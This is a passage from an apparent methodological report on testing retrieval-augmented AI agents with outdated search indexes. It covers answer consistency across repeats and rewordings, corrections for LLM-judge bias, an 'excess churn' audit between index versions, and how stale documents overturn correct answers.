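It makes sense to count abstentions as answers in the main result, since a user who asks twice and gets two abstentions has received the same response twice. Testers can then repeat the calculation without abstentions to see how much they change the result. This second figure needs at least two answered runs per question, so if an index causes many abstentions, some questions will drop out in that condition but not in the others. Testers should then compare only the questions that remain in all conditions. Under either method, an abstention does not count towards a consistent outdated error.

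### Repeats and rewordings

Asking an identical question ten times shows how much the answer depends on chance, but not how much it depends on the wording.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* measures consistency across rewordings of a question by comparing every pair of answers and averaging the scores. If a pair scores 1 when the meanings match and 0 when they don't, this average is the unbiased agreement rate. The paper tested Llama 3.1 8B without random sampling, so the differences came from the wording. On one set of trivia questions, the passages retrieved for two rewordings overlapped by only 33% on average, and a judge model rated the answers 78% consistent. Consistency rose to 89% when the model was given the same passages for every rewording. On a set of multi-step questions, consistency was 48% with separate searches and 70% with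 fixed passages. The wording therefore affected both the search and how the model used the passages.

Rewording a question is a harder test of a consistent outdated error than repeating it verbatim. If ten wordings lead the agent to ten different sets of pages and it still answers Denver each time, the error does not depend on one badly ranked page.

Testers should keep the two kinds of variation apart. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) does so with 20 factual questions, each in a neutral version and two versions with an irrelevant cue. It ran each version 20 times, then shuffled the 60 responses and had a judge group them by meaning without seeing which version they came from. If G is the group and V is the version, the total spread of the answers splits into

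H(G) = I(G; V) + H(G | V)

Here H is entropy, a measure of spread, I(G; V) is the part of it associated with the version, and H(G | V) is the part that remains within a version. The leading models hardly varied, and each gave the same answer every time to at least 17 of the 20 questions. Where answers varied noticeably, most of the spread was within a version. These models answered without searching, though, so the result does not show how much wording matters to an agent with an index.

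The split would be informative if a model answered Denver ten times to one wording and Chicago ten times to another. Its answers would vary only between wordings, but pooling all 20 would give an agreement rate of 180/380, or 0.47, and make the model look erratic.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) asks for some probability estimates in three wordings and separates the error that persists in all of them from the noise that rewording adds. A time-shifted test could likewise report how many consistent outdated errors occur under the original wording and how many persist under every wording. Every wording must keep the question date and avoid hinting at the trade.

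### How many runs are enough

Three runs can be enough to estimate average accuracy on a large test set. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper about a family of Arabic language models, reports three runs of each model on every benchmark, with almost 90% of the scores varying by less than one percentage point. Scores varied more on small sets. On one with 100 questions, the standard deviation between runs averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2 for one model. A time-shifted set may have fewer than 100 questions whose answers have changed.

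Measuring consistency on individual questions takes more runs. Yagubyan found that ten runs gave only moderately stable estimates of how similar an agent's tool sequences were, with a correlation of 0.66 between scores from the two halves of the runs. Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question, which they found sufficient for stable estimates of bias and variance. If all ten runs give the answer Denver, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of some other answer is still 26%. After thirty identical answers, it is about 10%.

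Extra runs cannot make up for a shortage of questions. Suppose an outdated index always leads to the right answer on 10% of changed facts and never does on the rest. Repeating a question then adds no information about accuracy, so an estimate from 20 questions has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 20), or about 7 percentage points, regardless of the number of runs. Halving that error would take 80 questions. Ten runs on each of 20 questions are therefore not equivalent to 200 independent observations.

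### Errors by automatic judges

A test with 100 questions, three conditions and ten runs each produces 3,000 responses to label. Testers can label many of them by matching against lists of accepted names, and they usually give the rest to another language model. That model also has a training cutoff, so it may label answers as if Varga still played for Denver.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judge models. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a response to mark against that reference. The researchers then replaced the reference with an answer that contradicted what the judge had learned in training. On questions from FreshQA, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell from 98% to 90% when the new reference was plausible, and from 97% to 64% when it was a random answer of the same type. Accuracy fell most when the response matched the new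 reference, because the judges often marked such responses wrong. GPT-5's accuracy fell much less, by 0.3 and 2.4 points.

The updated answer to a time-shifted question is usually plausible, so the smaller falls for plausible references are more relevant here. Lee and colleagues also found a smaller problem with fast-changing facts, possibly because judges have weaker beliefs about them. Asking GPT-4o to reason before marking reduced the fall for plausible references from 8.4 to 2.1 points but did not help with random ones. *Task Matters* (2025) also reports that GPT-4o rejected answers that matched the reference but contradicted its own knowledge. The paper suggests that stronger models might be worse, because GPT-5.2 had the steepest losses in its tests of conflicting information. However, Lee and colleagues measured marking directly, and their results for GPT-5 suggest the opposite.

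An out-of-date judge does most harm to the scores of an up-to-date index. Suppose it recognises 85% of the correct answers to changed questions and 99% of the wrong ones. A true accuracy of 0.90 would then come out as 0.77, and a true accuracy of 0.10 as 0.09. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for such errors using a sample that people have labelled. Let q₁ be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The share of all answers that it accepts, p, depends on the true accuracy A:

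p = A·q₁ + (1 − A)(1 − q₀)

Solving for A gives

A = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With the unrounded score of 0.766, this recovers the true accuracy of 0.90. The confidence interval has to account for the limited size of both the labelled sample and the test set.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one correction for several models if the judge marks some models' answers more accurately than others. The same problem can arise between changed and unchanged questions. The judge's old knowledge is still right for unchanged facts, so it might recognise 99% of the correct answers to those questions. In a labelled sample with four unchanged questions for every changed one, it would recognise about 96% on average. Correcting the score on the changed questions with that average would give an accuracy of 0.79 instead of 0.90. Testers therefore need separate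 labelled samples for changed and unchanged questions, and preferably for each condition as well.

Researchers can ask the judge only which team a response names and have a program compare that team with the answer key. The judge then does not have to decide what is true, which would probably prevent many of these mistakes.

Giving the judge a list of known changes is riskier. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four judges to spot answers that cited a replaced internet standard. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, and in some conditions they also saw a line from a record of replacements from which the researchers had removed half the entries. For the 24 replacements missing from the record, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 outdated citations when it had only the documents, but only one when it also had the record.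 GPT-5.5's catches fell from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 17 to 9. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches but also brought back false alarms. A judge might likewise accept "Denver" as current if a list of transfers omitted Varga's.

Shah and colleagues counted an outdated citation as caught only when the judge explained that a newer document had replaced the cited one. They also included the same citations with question dates before the replacement, when the old document was still correct. In a pilot, one open model flagged almost every old citation regardless of the question date. Testers can check their own judge by including some "Denver" answers to a question dated March 2026, which the judge should label as current.

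## Comparing answers from an older and a newer index

An agent's answer can change after an index update even if the update didn't cause the change. Suppose testers ask which team Varga plays for, and the agent answers Denver with the May copy of the basketball pages and Chicago with the September copy. If it also answers Chicago one time in ten with the May copy, two runs on that copy could have produced the same pair of answers. Testers therefore need to know how often the answer changes when the index stays the same.

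The search itself may not add to this variation. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) reports that five repeated searches returned identical documents for every type of index it tested, all built with the vector search library FAISS. The model is a more likely source. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), small numerical differences between runs mostly affect tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly matter for those near 0 or 1. An agent that writes its own search queries also adds variation.

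### The Snapshot Compatibility Audit

Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, propose a way to subtract this variation, which they call the Snapshot Compatibility Audit. Testers ask each question twice with the old index and twice with the new one. Let W be the share of same-index pairs that agree, and let C be the share of the four old-new pairs that agree. Averaged over the questions, the difference is the excess answer churn:

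D = W − C

D is positive if answers from different indexes disagree more often than answers from the same index. To see what it measures, let p_a be the probability of answer a with the old index and q_a its probability with the new one. Over many runs, W approaches ½(Σ p_a² + Σ q_a²), the mean of the two agreement rates, and C approaches Σ p_a q_a. Subtracting gives

D = ½ Σ (p_a − q_a)²

which is zero only when both indexes lead to every answer equally often.

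Suppose the May copy produces the answer Denver with probability 0.9 and Chicago with probability 0.1, and the September copy reverses these probabilities. The agreement rate within each index is again 0.82. An answer from one index matches an answer from the other with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the excess churn is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. The second formula gives the same result, ½(0.8² + 0.8²). Testers who asked only once per index would see the answer change 82% of the time and might attribute all of this change to the update, although two answers from the same index also disagree 18% of the time.

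The correction matters most for questions whose answers vary a lot. In the previous section's example, two closed-book answers disagreed 72% of the time. If an agent's answers varied that much and neither copy affected them, most would still differ between a single run on each copy. The update would appear to have changed them, even though the excess churn would be zero.

Two runs per index give little information about any one question. If the agent answers Denver and then Chicago with each index, neither same-index pair agrees but half of the old-new pairs do, so D = −0.5. Ning and Li keep such negative values because removing them would raise the average.

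They also froze the retrieved documents for each question and index, so their repeated runs measure only variation in the model's answers. If an agent runs its own searches, testers should repeat the whole run, including the searches. Otherwise, one lucky search with the newer index could look like an effect of the update.

### What happened when an index grew

Ning and Li tried the audit on FineWeb, a large collection of web text that their search service had split into seven shards. The small index held the first shard, and the large one held all seven. They took 400 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and gave a DeepSeek model the eight best-matching documents for each question. The prompt, model and search method stayed the same. A judge model then compared the answers by meaning, with no indication of which index each came from.

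Two answers from the same index had the same meaning 89.1% of the time, while two answers from different indexes did 78.9% of the time. The difference, or excess churn, was 10.25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 13.4). The share of answers that exactly matched the answer key fell by only 1.50 points.

The need for repeats is even clearer when the answers are compared word for word, because 81% of old-new pairs differed, but so did 75% of same-index pairs.

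Accuracy hardly changed because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Of 800 comparisons between an answer from the small index and one from the large index, 46 went from matching the key to not matching it, and 34 went the other way. Another 155 went from one non-matching answer to another, which does not affect accuracy. The changes did not show up in consistency either, since answers from the same index agreed 88.5% of the time with the small index and 89.75% with the large one.

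Ning and Li call a question a stable flip if both answers from the small index have one meaning and both answers from the large index have another. The 40 stable flips among the 400 questions account for 10.00 of the 10.25 points of excess churn. For example, when asked about Darth Vader's ship, the model answered "The Devastator" twice with the small index and "The Executor" twice with the large one.

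Some flips are improvements. The model answered "UNKNOWN" twice with the small index when asked who plays Jill Bigelow in the television series *Line of Duty*, and correctly named Polly Walker twice with the large one. But in 35 of the 40 flips, none of the four answers matched the key, so exact matching could not show whether the change was for better or worse. A non-matching answer is not always false, because a long answer can contain the right name and still fail to match, and some questions have several defensible answers. One question was about the top three in the Grand National, a yearly horse race, but gave no year, and the model switched from the 2013 result to the 2019 one.

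Two runs per index are also rather few to establish that a flip is stable. If a model answered Denver half the time and Chicago half the time with either index, one in eight such questions would look like a stable flip by chance. The count of flips is not corrected for this, although the excess churn is.

The effect was smaller on 200 quiz questions from TriviaQA. Excess churn was 2.1 points, the interval (0.1 to 4.5) barely excludes zero, and five questions flipped. Accuracy rose by 1.25 points. With another DeepSeek model on 100 of the Natural Questions items, excess churn was 8.75 points and accuracy rose by 3 points.

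These results are good evidence that answers can change while accuracy stays about the same, but the experiment did not test the effect of an index's age. Ning and Li enlarged the index without refreshing it. Documents from the extra shards pushed others out of the top eight, so on average the two indexes had only 1.2 of the eight documents in common. Ning and Li also added the shards in one fixed order and used only DeepSeek models, so the rate of 10 points may not carry over to other systems.

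### Wanted and unwanted movement

Excess churn doesn't show which way answers changed. D would still be 0.64 if the September copy changed the answer from Chicago back to Denver. Time-shifted questions reveal the direction because testers know which answers should change. When a newer index replaces an outdated one, answers should move from superseded to current for questions whose correct answer has changed, and correct answers to the other questions should stay the same.

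Suppose an update affects a set of 20 changed and 80 unchanged questions as follows, with two possible answers per question.

| Questions | Accuracy with the old index | Accuracy with the new index | Excess churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 unchanged | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| 20 changed | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| All 100 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

The update corrected most of the outdated answers and damaged a fifth of the answers to unchanged questions. The bottom row makes it look as if the update changed some answers with no overall effect, so testers should report the two groups separately. They should also report accuracy next to excess churn, because squaring makes small shifts look tiny. A serious fall in accuracy, from 0.90 to 0.70, produces an excess churn of only 0.04.

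The newer index may give a different but still wrong answer to a changed question, such as Toronto instead of Denver. A different answer to an unchanged question can be an improvement if the old answer was wrong. The four labels from the previous section are enough to tell these cases apart.

Researchers who study model updates make a similar distinction. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term "negative flip" for an answer that was right with the old model and is wrong with the new one. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) treats changes from a wrong answer to a correct one as ideal and changes between two wrong answers as harmless. For an index update, changes between wrong answers are worth recording too. If an agent's answer changes from Toronto to Denver, its search has probably started to find pages about the right player, but those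 pages are still old.

Published rates of negative flips are not always comparable. The 2020 paper divides the number of negative flips by the total number of questions, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides it by the number of questions the old model got right. If a system answers 74 of 100 questions correctly with the old index and gets four of those wrong with the new one, the rate is 4% by the first definition and 5.4% by the second.

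*TemporalWiki* (2022) already scored changed and unchanged facts separately, using successive copies of Wikidata to test models after further training. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) pairs each changed fact with a similar one whose answer should stay the same, much like the question about a player who stayed in Denver.

*Beyond Endpoint Scores* (Choi, 2026) shows why the unchanged group matters for retrieval. Choi followed 4,739 changes in Wikidata over 24 months and added them to an index month by month. With this index, small language models chose the right answer for 99.9% of the changed facts in a multiple-choice test. But their accuracy on unrelated trivia questions fell by 5 points, which a test of the changed facts alone would have missed.

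In *When Knowledge Changes*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) test for both kinds of movement by deliberately editing the documents. The answer should change if an edit changes a fact, and stay the same if the edit only adds typing errors or splits the text into chunks at different points. Across five question sets and 28,500 altered versions, the system broke these rules in about 5% to 10% of cases on average. In one case, moving the chunk boundaries changed the system's answer about a runner's main obstacle from an ankle sprain to the difficulty of combining training with a full-time job. The rate was highest, between 11.5% and 27.6%, when the edit added a passage that contradicted the original.

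This method needs no answer key, so a company could use it on its own documents. But some of the violations may be ordinary variation in the system's answers. Kim and colleagues used ten trials to select questions that the system could answer only with the documents, which should have removed the questions with the most erratic answers. They repeated the judge's verdicts on 100 cases but did not have the system answer again from the edited documents.

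### Estimating the change question by question

Since both indexes answer the same questions, testers should calculate the difference on each question and then average. This is a paired comparison. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the average as

SE = √(Var(d) / N)

where d is the difference on one question and N is the number of questions. Pairing helps because some questions are hard with either index, and that shared difficulty drops out of the difference.

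Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates the gain with 164 programming problems. If a typical model solves half of them, two models have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and adding averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. In an index comparison, pairing would probably help most on the unchanged questions, which should be about equally hard with either index. An outdated index fails on the changed questions whether they are easy or hard, so pairing has less shared difficulty to remove.

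The unit of analysis is the question, because repeated runs on one question are not independent observations. Miller found that ignoring such dependence can make results seem far more precise than they are. On a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

Ning and Li handle this with a bootstrap that resamples whole questions. It draws 400 questions at random from the original 400, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the answers to each. It then recalculates the excess churn. After 50,000 draws, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers the same kind of resampling. Different wordings of the same question also have to stay together. Questions about two players exchanged in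 the same trade probably belong together too, because one missing article could make both answers wrong.

In the Varga example, where D is 0.64 for every question, two runs per index on 20 changed questions would give a standard error of about 11 percentage points. With 80 changed questions, it would be just under 6.

A test should also show no effect where there is none. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) checks this by comparing two independent samples from the same model before comparing a model with its retrained version. Testers can do the same by comparing two sets of runs on the May copy, where the excess churn should be close to zero.

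Kaplan also recommends stating how large a change the test could have missed. This is particularly useful for unchanged questions, where testers hope to find no change in the answers. If they find no stable flips among 80 unchanged questions, the true rate could still be almost 4% at the 95% confidence level.

If a provider replaced the hosted model after the runs on the May copy but before those on the September copy, any resulting change in the answers would look like an effect of the index. Alternating between the two copies reduces this risk. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares differences within and between samples, much as the audit does, to check which model a provider is running.

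### Fixing the rules before seeing the answers

Testers who choose the rules after seeing the answers can easily produce the result they expect. They might drop questions that don't fit, reword the prompt, or lower the threshold for a consistent outdated error from ten out of ten runs to nine.

Ning and Li guarded against this by working in a fixed order. They selected the questions by a rule that ignored their content, stored the retrieved documents, collected every answer, had the judge compare the answers, and only then opened the answer key. They accepted "UNKNOWN" as an answer and did not ask again. They also preregistered a success criterion for Natural Questions, which required an excess churn of at least 3 points by exact wording and lower confidence bounds above zero for both wording and meaning. They defined stable flips only after this analysis, so the 40 flips help explain the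 result but do not confirm a prediction.

Registration offers less protection when the model already exists, because a researcher could have tried the test privately first. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the whole procedure, including prompts, settings, rules for reading answers and exclusions, then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this on two tasks with no real effect, and about 73% of the set-ups that produced a false effect with one model did not produce one with the next.

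Time-shifted tests could apply the same idea to facts. In December, testers could register the question wording, the rule for choosing facts and the analysis, then use only facts that change between January and June. Nobody could tune the test to those answers, because the changes would not have happened yet when the test was registered.

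## What an outdated document does to the answer

Most published experiments on outdated evidence put a document straight into the model's prompt, rather than swapping one index for another, and check whether the answer changes. This leaves out the search, but it tests in isolation whether a model that has learned about Varga's move to Chicago still answers Chicago when the prompt includes a page that lists Varga in Denver.

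### Correct answers that one document overturned

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals, cases in which an official position replaced an earlier one. Of these, 100 are in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in platform policy and 60 in software. In medicine, for example, vitamin D with calcium was once a standard recommendation for preventing fractures. In law, for example, the US Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies.

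For each reversal, the team wrote an up-to-date and an outdated document in the same format, both based on dated official sources. The documents are very short, just a header with the year and then the recommended approach. A model first answered the question without a document and then with the outdated one. The poisoning rate is

P = (answers correct without the document but not with it) / (answers correct without the document)

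Questions that the model got wrong on its own don't count, so P leaves out errors that the document did not cause.

The share of correct answers lost to an outdated document depended heavily on the prompt. With a neutral header and no instruction, Llama 3.1 8B lost 30% of its correct medical answers and Qwen2.5 7B lost 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document wherever it conflicted with their own knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Each model lost 19 more answers and regained none. Without that instruction, calling the document "most current" raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61% but had no clear effect on Llama's. It had no clear effect on either model once the instruction was in the prompt.

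The neutral figures are the better estimate of a document's effect by itself. Outside medicine, they were 15% to 17% for Llama and 29% to 44% for Qwen. But a company may well tell its system to rely on the retrieved documents, and its users would then see rates closer to the higher ones. The next table gives the poisoning rates with both the instruction and the "most current" header.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
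|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models were not consistently more resistant, since Llama 3.1 70B has both the highest and the lowest rate in the table. Better knowledge did not help much in medicine either. Without documents, GPT-5.5 answered between 92% and 100% of the questions correctly, depending on the domain, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, compared with only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The samples in those last three domains are small. Medicine may be worse because a withdrawn recommendation can still sound defensible for some patients, whereas a removed software function stops working.

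The team also gave six models the up-to-date documents for the medical questions, with the same instruction. No correct answer became wrong, which makes it unlikely that the losses with outdated documents were random. The models now correctly answered 97% to 100% of the questions they had not got right on their own.

The models almost always followed current evidence and followed outdated evidence somewhat less often. The up-to-date document gave the model an answer it lacked, while the outdated one contradicted an answer it already had. A model is probably less likely to adopt an answer that contradicts its own, whether or not the document is true, so the difference doesn't show that the models could partly tell current evidence from outdated evidence.

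### The same document at two dates

An outdated document differs from a current one in what it recommends as well as in its age. To separate the two, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old recommendation stopped applying. They kept the old document, the question, the two answer options and the instructions identical, and changed only the evaluation date. On one date the document was still valid, and on the other it was not. They scored each model by

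G = R(valid) − R(outdated)

where R is the share of questions on which the model chose the old answer. A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and a model that ignores the date scores 0.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
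| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the prompt gave only dates, the two large models made the required switch on 6 and 7 of the 50 questions. Once the prompt stated when the document stopped applying, they switched on 47 to 50.

Dates alone had so little effect partly because they don't show whether the page is still correct. Seven months separate a roster page from May and a question about December, but most players stay with their team for longer than that. To change its answer from Denver to Chicago, the model has to recall the trade and connect it to the page. With a line such as "valid until 8 July 2026", the model only has to compare two dates.

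The team's experiments on the models' internal workings fit this reading. When they copied the internal state at the evaluation date from one prompt into the other, the preferred answer changed with it. Copying the state at the document's own date had almost no effect. Some of the components responsible also took part in ordinary date comparisons and in deciding whether a number exceeds a threshold. The near-perfect scores therefore show that large models can apply an expiry date when someone supplies it, but not that they can work one out.

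A score near 0 also doesn't show which answer the model chose, because a model that chooses the new answer on both dates gets the same score as one that chooses the old answer on both.

Search software can use dates before the model sees any document. The team tested a re-ranker, a program that reorders the search results, on an index with one up-to-date and two outdated documents per question. It took the four best matches and scored each one by

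score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions a replacement

Re-ranking with correct dates lowered the poisoning rates of Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but the rates still ranged from 53% to 61%. Without dates, three of the four rates fell by 1 to 4 points and one rose slightly. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never selected the up-to-date document. Re-ranking would not help an agent whose index lacks the new page, because a copy from May cannot include a trade from July.

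### Four things a search can return

Ouyang and colleagues tested whole systems with 10,000 of the questions they had generated from changes in Wikipedia. Their search engine held current and earlier versions of the articles, so a search could return a current passage, an outdated one, both, or neither. The prompt included the current date, each passage's last modification date, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information.

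A judge model marked each response as perfect (1 point), missing (0 points, for expressing uncertainty) or harmful (−1 point, for a wrong or misleading answer). A model that is wrong more often than right therefore scores lower than one that always declines. Llama 3.1 70B did best overall, with 65% perfect, 22% missing and 13% harmful responses.

All three models did well when the search returned only current passages. Adding an outdated passage made them less accurate and led to more harmful responses. When the search returned neither kind, the models mostly said they were unsure. When it returned only outdated passages, they often gave a confident wrong answer, even though the dates were in the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that outdated information is more dangerous than no relevant information.

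This comparison groups questions by what the search found, so those with only outdated passages may differ from the others in other ways that affect the answers.

Two smaller experiments avoid this problem and support the same conclusion. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models on the same 74 questions twice, showing the newer fact alongside either an unrelated fact or an obsolete one. Qwen2.5 answered all 74 correctly with the unrelated fact but only 33 with the obsolete one, and it gave the old answer to the other 41. Qwen3 lost nine correct answers when the obsolete fact replaced the unrelated one. *I Don't Know* (2026) gave two models irrelevant passages for 30 questions under four set-ups, and 234 of the 240 responses expressed uncertainty.

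### From abstention to error

Replacing an irrelevant passage with an outdated one can make a model answer wrongly instead of abstaining. But it makes the model's answers more consistent only if they would otherwise have varied.

Suppose an agent declines to name Varga's team in all ten runs when it finds only irrelevant pages, and answers Denver in all ten when it finds the old roster page. Accuracy is zero in both cases, and the agreement rate is 1 if abstentions count as one answer. The outdated page makes the agent much more harmful without making its answers more consistent. In the opening example, though, the closed-book answers varied, so the same page raises the agreement rate from 0.27 to 1. The scores of Ouyang and colleagues cannot show such a change in consistency, because they count how many questions received each mark, not whether a model would repeat its answer.

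A search that returns only irrelevant passages may also affect the answer, by prompting a model to decline a question it might have answered from memory without documents. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) asked 28 models about current Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises and on what conditions, and gave them an explicit way to decline. Without documents, 24 of the models declined less than 5% of the time, although their rates of confident error ranged from 7% to 48%. Claude Fable 5.1 never declined and was wrong on 16% of the questions.

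Without the outdated page, most current models would usually answer rather than abstain, so adding the page would usually replace one answer with another. Whether that makes the answers more consistent depends on how much they varied without the page.

### Whether models hold back

A model could avoid the error by declining to answer when its document may be out of date. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *NewsEdits 2.0* with sentences that journalists had later revised. GPT-4 saw only the older version of each sentence and was asked questions about it. For example, one sentence reported that the White House was on lockdown, and the question was "Can I visit the White House right now?" GPT-4 had also written the questions, in three groups based on how likely the answer was to conflict with a later version. The table shows how often GPT-4 abstained.

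| Information about the sentence's age | No conflict | Possible conflict | Likely conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| General warning that it might be outdated | 30% | 87% | 99% |
| Predicted chance of a change (low, medium or high) | 11% | 74% | 96% |
| Whether the sentence did in fact change | 12% | 76% | 94% |

Without a warning, GPT-4 never declined to answer. A general warning made it decline questions as intended, but also many that were supposed to be safe to answer. Predictions from a small model trained on past revisions reduced these unnecessary refusals.

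The group names can be misleading. Even in the "no conflict" group, GPT-4 should have abstained on 44% of the questions. Without a warning it never abstained, so its score of 56% correct decisions is the share of questions it should have answered. With the general warning, it made the right decision slightly less often (53%), which means that it often abstained on the wrong questions. With the predictions, it made the right decision 59% of the time.

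Other prompts have had mixed effects. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that a system prompt describing when not to answer increased abstention without greatly reducing the answers to answerable questions. Lai and Huang gave models false passages and found that a prompt they call "Verify" made the results worse. On events from before its cutoff, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 43% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 75% with "Verify". Its accuracy with true passages also fell, from 92% to 63%. The passages were false rather than outdated, but the result is a reason not to assume that any request for caution will help.

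Even a method that succeeds in making a system more cautious can reduce its confident answers when the passages are relevant. In *I Don't Know*, one extension designed to make a GPT-based system express uncertainty cut these answers from 22 to 12 out of 30. Such a system would have difficulty detecting an outdated page, because the page is relevant and gives a complete answer.

Recognising that a document may be old also does not reliably protect the answer. Ahmed and colleagues asked two small models to label each medical document as current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen2.5 7B labelled 76 of the 87 outdated documents uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 superseded, but it gave 39 of the up-to-date documents the same label, so its labels did little to separate old documents from current ones. When instructed in a separate prompt to follow the document, Qwen lost 36 of 49 correct answers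 on questions where it had labelled the document uncertain, and Llama lost 35 of 53. Of these 71 lost answers, 65 became the superseded answer and six were unclear.

### What repeated sampling has shown

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have repeatedly tested the same questions, ones whose answers have changed, both with an outdated document and without retrieval. The first part of the claim, that an outdated index makes answers steadier, has therefore not been tested directly.

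Ahmed and colleagues generally ran each combination of model, question and document once, at temperature zero. Such a run shows only which answer is most likely, so a model that gives Denver a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 would both answer Denver. If Chicago were the only alternative, their agreement rates in ordinary sampling would be 0.50 and 0.98. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, also removed random variation, and repeated the experiments on new questions rather than rerunning the old ones. Julka and Ning and Li sampled repeatedly, but neither study varied the age of the documents.

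The nearest evidence comes from *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) and *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the experiment. Both teams took ten samples per question from three models with about 7 billion parameters, with and without a Wikipedia passage. On facts classed as changing over time, the passage lowered semantic entropy for every model. In the repeat experiment, entropy fell from 17.3 to 14.8 for Llama 2, from 11.3 to 10.6 for Mistral and from 11.0 to 10.3 for Qwen2. On facts classed as static, entropy barely changed, and for Mistral it rose slightly.

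These drops only weakly support the claim. The altered passages replaced the right answer with a similar name, not with an answer that had once been correct. Many of the "changing" facts may never have changed, because the classification relied on the number of Wikidata edits, and more than half of these facts had only two.

The entropy formula is a further problem. It differs from the simple version based on counts:

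SE = −(1/V) Σ log p(g)

Here V is the number of different meanings among the samples, and p(g) is the total probability of the sampled answers with meaning g. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long answer scores high even if every sample means the same thing. An answer of 15 tokens, each with probability 0.5, contributes about 10 on its own. Part of the drop could therefore come from shorter or more predictable wording.

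Retrieval can also make errors less consistent. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) compared answers across different prompt wordings, with and without retrieval. Many questions that had produced the same error under every wording produced varying answers once the model had retrieved documents. A smaller number went from varying answers to the same error. The paper attributes the variation to the search, which returned different passages for different wordings. An outdated index might cause less variation where all its pages on a subject agree, but nobody seems to have tested that.

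The second part of the claim, that an outdated index makes answers no more accurate, has much better support. Llama 3.1 70B answered 64 of the 87 medical questions correctly without a document, but only six of those correctly after reading the outdated one. Even if the document had corrected all 23 other answers, accuracy would have fallen from 74% to 33%. The losses were smaller with neutral prompts, so the conclusion there depends on the assumption that a document stating the old answer rarely leads a model to the new one. That assumption seems safe for single documents, but a whole index could contain hints of a later change.

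The evidence that an outdated document makes a model's answers steadier is still indirect at best. Van Buuren's experiment showed that an accurate paragraph removes most of the variation in a model's answers, and an outdated paragraph is just as definite, so it may do the same. But the answers may not become any steadier in the cases where accuracy falls most. A model that knows about the trade might answer Chicago ten times out of ten from memory and Denver ten times out of ten with the old page. Its accuracy would drop from 1 to 0 while its agreement rate stayed at 1.

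The missing experiment would need only 9,510 responses per model, with each of the 317 questions asked ten times without documents, ten times with the outdated document and ten times with the up-to-date one.

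## When the index holds both the old and the new version

In the opening example, the September copy of the basketball pages contained Varga's new roster page. The agent still answered Denver in one of ten runs, because a search returned an old season preview. Many real collections probably also contain both old and new versions, since people add new pages more readily than they delete old ones.

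If a copy contains only the Denver pages, the agent has to rely on memory to answer "Chicago". A mixed copy contains the right answer, but the agent's response depends on which pages the search returns, in what order, and how the model handles the contradiction. Checking the index's date doesn't catch the problem, because the September copy was made after Varga moved and can still produce the outdated answer.

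### Why similarity cannot pick the current version

The question "Which team does Jonas Varga play for?" names Varga but neither team, so a sentence that puts Varga in Denver matches it about as well as one that puts Varga in Chicago. Suppose each sentence's vector is the sum of a part that both share (the player, the sport, playing for a team) and a part t for the team. With q as the question's vector, the difference between their scores is

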